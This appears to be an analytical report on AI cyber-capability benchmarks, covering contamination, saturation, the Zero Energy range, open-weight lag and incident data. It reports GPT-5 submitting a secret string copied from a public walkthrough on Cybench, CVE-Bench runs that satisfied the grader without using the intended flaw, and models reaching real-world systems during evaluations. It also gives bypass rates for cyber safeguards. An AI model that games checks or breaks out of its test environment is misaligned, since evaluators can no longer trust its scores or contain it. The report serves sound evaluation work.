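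*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) tested vulnerability detection on 200 samples of Java code. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.49 on all the samples and 0.53 on those with CVEs from after its training cutoff. DeepSeek-V3's fell slightly, from 0.30 on all the samples to 0.29 on the newer CVEs, although Szolnoki and Antal write that all four of the strongest models did better on the newer ones. They sorted the samples by CVE date, but a fix can be public before its CVE is, so a model could have seen the fix for a sample dated after its cutoff.

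Unlike most researchers, Zibaeirad and Vieira knew which CVEs the models' fine-tuning data contained, because they had fine-tuned the models themselves. The models did not do consistently better on those CVEs. However, their verdicts were close to guesses on everything, so the result is weak evidence about models that can do the task.

It is also hard to interpret a result where scores don't drop on newer tasks. *Test of Time* (2025) found no drop for eight models from four families on mathematics and physics questions spanning 26 months. The newer tasks may be easier, as they probably were in the *Diffploit* team's check on five recent CVEs.

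Finding tasks newer than the models' training data is a growing problem. *Beyond Passing Tests* lists a June 2026 cutoff for Anthropic's current models, which leaves only a few months of newer vulnerabilities. A 2025 CVE that was safe for testing GPT-4o is no longer safe for testing these models. DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers state no cutoff. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) found that only three of its CVEs were newer than any tested model's cutoff, too few for a comparison.

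### Real and artificial vulnerabilities

Another defence is to change the flaw into a form the model can't have seen. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues, November 2025) tested 14 models on 15 real Java vulnerabilities and 41 artificial versions of them.

The artificial versions came from an earlier project, in which a small code model altered the developers' fixed code. Only about 4% of the altered programs failed the security tests in the same way as the original flaw, and the study used only those. For the weather program, an artificial version could contain this check:

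```c
if (month < 0 && month > 11) return -1;
```

No number is both below 0 and above 11, so the check never rejects anything.

Each model received only the vulnerable function and a statement that it contained a vulnerability, and had one attempt to repair it. A repair succeeded if the program compiled and passed the tests for that vulnerability.

| Model | Real repaired (of 15) | Artificial repaired (of 41) |
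|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 (46.7%) | 7 (17.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B Qwen version) | 6 (40.0%) | 8 (19.5%) |
| GPT-4 | 6 (40.0%) | 3 (7.3%) |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6 (40.0%) | 2 (4.9%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5 (33.3%) | 4 (9.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 (33.3%) | 3 (7.3%) |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 5 (33.3%) | 3 (7.3%) |
| GPT-4o | 5 (33.3%) | 2 (4.9%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 (33.3%) | 1 (2.4%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 5 (33.3%) | 1 (2.4%) |
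| GPT-4 (June 2023 snapshot) | 4 (26.7%) | 3 (7.3%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 (26.7%) | 2 (4.9%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023 snapshot) | 4 (26.7%) | 2 (4.9%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 (20.0%) | 2 (4.9%) |

On average, the models repaired 33% of the real vulnerabilities and 7.5% of the artificial ones. Garg and colleagues conclude that models have trouble generalising beyond patterns they have already seen.

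Much of the gap arises because the artificial cases are weighted toward three vulnerabilities that no model repaired even in their real form. These three supply 23 of the 41 artificial cases, and one of them needed a change to a file that the models never saw. Without them, the averages are 42% for real cases and 17% for artificial ones, a ratio of about 2.5, down from more than 4.

The rest of the gap isn't clear evidence of memorisation either. The developers' fixed function is a correct answer to both versions, so a model that had memorised it could reproduce it in either case. The original code might trigger that memory better than the altered code, but the study didn't test this. The artificial flaws may also be harder to notice, since a check that is present but wrong looks much like a working one.

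All 14 models reproduced the official two-line fix for a flaw in an encryption library, which looks like recall. But the fix switches to a widely recommended encryption mode, so a model could produce it without having seen the patch. All the flaws with CVE numbers date from 2019 or earlier, so there were no newer ones to compare them with. The models are also old, and nobody has published the same test on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

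Artificial flaws can be easier to detect than real ones. *OpenAnt* (2026) cites a finding that detection accuracy was 10.5% higher on synthetic datasets than on real code, partly because artificial examples can contain clues to the answer.

Shen and colleagues stayed closer to real code. For *PatchBench*, they moved 213 old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same projects and altered the code around each fix, so that an agent couldn't reuse the old patch word for word. The top three agents still blocked the original PoC in over 97% of tasks, about the same rate as Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on the unaltered SEC-bench. Verbatim copying therefore can't explain scores this high, although an agent could still remember the idea behind a fix. Under stricter checks for security and normal behaviour, the top three solved only about half the tasks.

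Camporese and Massacci instead propose pointing the model at the wrong line in the prompt. A model that still returns the developers' fix may be remembering it. In their example, GPT-3.5 returned the fix even when told that the mistake was in a line containing only a curly bracket. But the model was shown the whole nine-line function, so it could have found the real mistake by reading the code. The paper describes a plan for a larger experiment but has no results from it yet.

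### Private tasks and fresh secrets

Keeping the tasks private stops a model from memorising the answers or looking them up, as long as nobody leaks them. But writing new tasks takes a lot of work. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, for example, had 63 vulnerabilities written by hand. Outsiders also can't check private tasks for mistakes. As a compromise, NIST suggests that developers publish the tasks but share the solutions only on request.

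Keeping tasks private doesn't fix a scoring program that accepts unintended solutions. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, a set of attack tasks on known vulnerabilities, includes some private tasks. In at least 4.8% of runs, a model produced the effect that the scoring program checks for without using the intended vulnerability.

If each run generates a new secret, a model can't pass by submitting one it has seen before. On Cybench, GPT-5 found a published walkthrough and submitted the secret string from it, which would have failed if the string had changed with every run. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* uses values generated for each run for this reason. The model may still remember how to solve the task, and an agent with internet access can read the method in a walkthrough.

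### Removing the repository's history

A test environment can contain the code's later history even when the visible code is the old version. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes this problem in SWE-Bench-Pro, a newer set of coding tasks. Its remedy is to run the same tasks with and without the later history. If scores fall when the history is removed, the agents had probably been using it.

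*Code Isn't Memory* (2026) found that deleting the labels that point to later versions is not enough to clean a project's history, because an agent can still retrieve the underlying data by its identifier. The study also deleted the data and checked that it was gone. A later audit of 386 runs found five in which the agent had read an older change to a file that the official fix also edits. Those changes are a legitimate part of the project's history, so removing them would alter the task.

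Other testers ban the commands. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) barred agents from fetching web pages or inspecting a project's history, and failed any run that used the history commands when they couldn't be disabled. These bans are strict, since an agent may have good reasons to read old changes, and some bug reports link to pages it needs. None of these measures removes a fix that the model learned in training.

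### Does it matter if the model remembers the fix?

Someone who maintains old software may not care where a repair comes from. If a model reproduces the official fix for `reading` from its training data and applies it correctly to a five-year-old copy of the weather program, the program's users are safer. Human developers also look up known fixes and read a project's history.

This is a good reply when the claim is about known vulnerabilities. Adapting a published security test to another version, as in the Java tasks, and carrying an official fix back to an older release both start from a public flaw. The natural baseline for such work is a developer with a search engine, or a script that copies the official patch. The model is most useful where the official patch doesn't fit the old code.

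The reply fails for claims about new vulnerabilities. As CAISI points out, a developer fixing a bug for the first time can't look up someone else's fix. A score that depends on recall will therefore overstate how well the model would do on a newly discovered flaw.

Having seen the answers in training can also distort many comparisons between models. A newer model may beat an older one on a set of 2025 CVEs only because its training data include the fixes. The same problem may partly explain why the general-purpose models beat TaRGET on the Java tests.

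Remembering a general lesson is different from remembering the answers. A model that has learned from thousands of projects to check an index before using it can apply that lesson to new code, as a human expert would.

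## What do these results say about real-world cyber risk?

A model can have real security skill without ever causing harm. Suppose a model can spot the missing bounds check in `reading`. For that to lead to harm, an attacker has to want something the weather company has, get hold of a model that will help, and find an unpatched copy of the program. The attacker then has to use the bad list lookup to reach something worth stealing before the company notices. The table divides this process into six steps.

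| Link | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Task skill | Can the model do one technical job, such as reproducing a known flaw? | Coding and security benchmarks |
| Whole operations | Can it combine many such jobs on a network and recover when one fails? | Cyber ranges |
| Access and safeguards | Can an attacker get the model, and will it help? | Refusal tests, access rules, open-weight releases |
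| Attackers' incentives | Is an attack with the model worth the cost and the risk? | Prices, intelligence on criminals and hostile states |
| Defenders' response | Do defenders fix the flaw first, or catch the intruder? | Patching records, exercises with live defenders |
| Damage | What do the victims lose? | Incident data |

A zero-shot coding test measures only the first step toward a real-world attack, and often only a small part of that step. DeepSeek-V3's 38.1% on the Java security tests, for example, is how often it could get a test to work on another version of a library, and nobody can convert that figure into the chance of a break-in.

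### Why are low and high scores both weak evidence?

A low score may only reflect a poor set-up, since better tools and more attempts can double a model's result. The score also applies only to the model tested. GPT-4o repaired none of the 23 Python vulnerabilities in VulnRepairEval, but an attacker today would use a newer model.

Attackers also don't need a high success rate. Suppose a model can get into 2% of the companies it targets, and each attempt costs $5. A criminal who tries 1,000 companies would spend $5,000 and get into about 20 of them, even though a 2% success rate looks harmless on a benchmark.

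A high score is hard to translate into real-world risk. Benchmarks often give the model information that an attacker would have to work for, such as the source code and a description of the flaw. Most use flaws that developers have already fixed, and nobody is watching for an intruder during the test. The same skill helps defenders, who may find the flaw first. AISI calls its own evaluations "an imperfect measure of AI's real-world impact".

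Scores are more informative when researchers repeat the same test on successive models, at least until the test becomes too easy.

### How long did CyberGym stay hard?

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,507 old vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, over seven times as many tasks as any earlier benchmark the paper lists. The vulnerabilities come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service. An agent receives the unpatched code and a short description of the flaw, including roughly where it is, and has to write a proof of concept (PoC). The PoC succeeds only if a sanitizer reports a crash when it runs on the unpatched code and no crash when it runs on the patched code.

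CyberGym is a reliable test of a narrow skill. It covers memory errors, almost all in C and C++, and a model can pass by crashing a program without taking control of it. In the main task, the model also gets a description of the flaw, which someone looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't have. A harder version leaves the description out.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result without extended reasoning, at 17.9%. GPT-5 scored 7.7% without reasoning and 22.0% with it. Models that other teams had fine-tuned for ordinary software engineering scored 2.0% or less. Wang and colleagues took these results as evidence that the benchmark was difficult.

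CyberGym is no longer difficult for the best models. Claude Opus 4.6, released six months after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, scores 74%, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI considers CyberGym "essentially saturated", meaning that the best models score about as high as they can. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. The prompt also doesn't make clear that only the described flaw counts, so an agent can fail a task by finding a different bug. Anthropic reports that frontier models cause a crash in more than 95% of tasks if any flaw counts.

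By July 2026, it was a common complaint that AI agents had outgrown public cyber benchmarks. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) cites David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, who told Axios that his company's agents beat every such benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, his team regarded the tests as "totally saturated". That may be an exaggeration, since a leading model released in February 2026 still failed about a quarter of CyberGym, though a good scaffold could have reduced that failure rate somewhat. Slater also has an interest in making his agents look strong.

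New benchmarks can saturate within months. ExploitBench, which Epoch AI listed as unsaturated in June 2026, measures how far a model gets in exploiting known flaws in part of a web browser. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have remembered some of the older flaws, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the 100% score is a poor guide to how well the model exploits recent flaws.

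GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a related benchmark. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that probably only 60–70% of the tasks are solvable. If the score covers the full set, the model has already reached about two-thirds of the practical maximum.

AISI avoids part of this problem by measuring how long an expert would need to do the tasks that models can complete. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this task length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. These rates mean growth of about 2.8 and 5.9 times a year, respectively. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

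### What does Zero Energy add?

Cyber ranges test the second link, whole operations. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI had planted a route for the models to find and estimated that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range.

Zero Energy, the harder range, has no planted route. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI published the results on December 1, 2026.

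| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The widely reported figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 are from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

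These runs are much better evidence about attack capability than a score on separate coding tasks, because the models had to choose and connect their own steps. The Astra models were also reliable on this network, with 12 successes in 12 runs (95% Wilson interval 76% to 100%). But 12 runs on one network are like 12 tasks about one CVE, so the interval does not show how often the model would succeed on other networks.

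Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's other limits. The models' cyber safeguards were off, so the test did not cover the third link. The range had automated security controls but no people watching for intruders and responding. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through.

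A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login details but effectively began with a foothold inside the network. The result is therefore stronger evidence about what they can do after a first break-in than about whether they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

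The lack of live defenders may matter most, because a model that works for 15 hours on a monitored network gives defenders a lot of time to notice it. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on individual tasks in network attack and in vulnerability research, but scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On that evidence, the large improvement between the two models did not extend to avoiding detection, which Zero Energy didn't test.

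AISI considers the result the minimum the models can do. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is weak evidence that it can't do the task, since AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a leap?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a large improvement in two skills, finding vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them. Because it considered the model dangerous, it gave access only to selected partners, who used it to secure important software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Critics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI examined the two skills separately in its June 2026 review.

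The evidence for a leap in exploitation ability is fairly strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks. Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Others used benchmarks too close to saturation to separate two strong models.

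There was no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, so Epoch AI looked at real software. At 21 notable organisations, high-severity and critical CVEs were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models, including Mythos Preview, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

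Some evidence suggests that Mythos Preview may not be much better at finding flaws than other models and tools. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, so companies may have found more flaws because they searched much more. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In curl, the data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found just one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found flaws any better than earlier tools.

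The curl result is limited evidence against the claimed leap in discovery. Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and several AI scanners had already examined it, so there may have been little left to find. Most software has had far less attention. AISLE's claim is also limited, because recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it among thousands of files. But showing a leap would require comparing Mythos Preview with an older model on the same code and the same budget, and none of the evidence in favour does this.

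Epoch AI similarly considers Mythos Preview clearly better at exploitation, but is unsure how much better it is at finding flaws for the same money. Its advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That could still matter a great deal in practice, because human checking takes up much of the time in this work.

Some critics also argued that GPT-5.5 was similarly skilled and that its launch caused no cyber catastrophe. This is evidence about the steps between a model having the skill and that skill causing harm. Safeguards, slow adoption by criminals and faster patching could each prevent a catastrophe even if the model has the skill.

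### Why do open-weight models matter so much?

When a company runs its own model, it can monitor users, ban accounts, improve safeguards and withdraw the model. It loses these controls once people have downloaded the weights, and it cannot recall the copies. People can then run the model where nobody can observe it, and they can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

Attackers' access to capable models therefore depends heavily on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model at the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026), did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short cyber tasks and as Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on cyber ranges.

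DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks five months after Opus 4.5 was released. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5 that was released seven months before V4-Pro. AISI treats the range results as less reliable because it has only a few ranges and because a model that is poor at long tasks in general may stall on them.

CAISI, the US government's testing body, ranked models similarly. It judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

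In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Epoch AI used different tests from AISI, and its estimate lies within AISI's range, so it does not show that the gap is growing again.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, an equally capable one would appear between about March and June 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI warns that its July result does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview.

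Price also matters because a low success rate is more profitable when attempts are cheap. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated an average cost of $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 45 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

DeepSeek-V3's scores from 2025 set a rough minimum for what freely available models can do. Anyone can still download the model, but an attacker has no reason to choose it over its successors.

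Open-weight models help defenders too. A hospital or a bank can run one on its own computers without sending private code to another company. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model-hosting company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Critics reply that defenders move too slowly for that, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can.

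### How do developers and governments use these results?

Developers use thresholds to turn test results into decisions. OpenAI rates the cyber skills of its models under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the top level, "Critical", if it meets either of two conditions:

- without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems;
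- given only a high-level goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets.

OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as "High", one level below "Critical". Before Astra's release, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating. Its November report then rated both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, as Critical.

Thesis9 reports that AISI considers the Zero Energy results to support this rating, particularly the second condition. Irregular's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra is harder to reconcile with the rating, because it found meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two groups may mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy followed many good security practices, but it had no live defenders and accidentally gave the models a head start. The rating seems reasonable as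 a precaution, though the evidence that the models can defeat a well-defended organisation is still incomplete.

Both conditions concern the first two links, skill and whole operations. The measures that follow from the rating act mainly on the third link. OpenAI reserves a more permissive version of the model for approved security users, whom it continues to monitor. For accounts it considers higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of requests.

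OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. These rates apply to single requests, and an attacker can make many, so 91.5% isn't the share of attackers who fail. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one did would be about 59%. This calculation is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent and monitoring may stop an account before the tenth.

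Governments use the results to judge how urgent the problem is. The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the day AISI published it. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates within hours. These steps would be sensible even if the danger were smaller than the test suggested, so the NCSC did not need to wait for better evidence.

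In the United States, federal agencies had until August 1, 2026, to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. The White House also has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk. The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, which developers have the least control over after release.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Defenders have already gained a great deal. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne pointed out that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in one update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform. It found and fixed several, including one that would have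 let an attacker impersonate other users.

Fixing flaws could favour defenders in the long run, because each fix protects everyone who installs the update, while attackers have to keep finding new flaws. This depends on how quickly people install updates, since publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. A delay between publishing a fix and shipping it is therefore riskier than it used to be.

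Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his warning that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He expects AI-enabled attacks to grow because automated defences are struggling to keep up.

The repair tests earlier in this report support that view. An attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt worked and loses little if it failed, but a defender needs a patch that removes the flaw without breaking anything else, which is much harder to check. A company that installed a model's patches without review could break its own service.

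AI's effect on attackers' costs may matter more here than its effect on their motives. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to help them attack faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. Criminals who already make money from simple attacks would gain enough from running them more cheaply, and have little need for original research of the kind that the Astra models did on Zero Energy.

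### What do real incidents show?

Incident data are the only direct evidence about the last link, and until recently they were reassuring. By September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, experts still hadn't seen exploitation rise in line with the number of vulnerabilities companies were finding.

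Later that month, however, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors have reported incidents in which attackers used AI agents originally developed by security testers. The NCSC attributes the lower cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of such software, along with cheap open models and the illegal resale of access to closed ones.

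The attacks were faster and more persistent than before, but not more inventive. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools didn't let typical attackers do anything they couldn't do before. The attacks were also easy to detect, and good basic security would have prevented nearly all of them.

These reports and the earlier ones can both be true. Attackers may have switched to AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway, in which case the number of AI-assisted attacks would rise faster than the total. The data are also incomplete, because investigators are more likely to notice a noisy AI agent than a quiet one and may not be able to tell whether a careful attacker used AI.

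The harm observed so far comes from cheap models and known weaknesses, while the most striking test results come from closed models doing original research with their safeguards off. A security team preparing for the attacks of late 2026 would learn more from how current open-weight models perform against ordinary, poorly maintained networks than from the top score on the hardest cyber range.

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means. Nobody had to misuse the models for this to happen, so neither limits on access nor a lack of criminal motive would have prevented these incidents. For this kind of risk, the controls around the test matter as much as the model's score.
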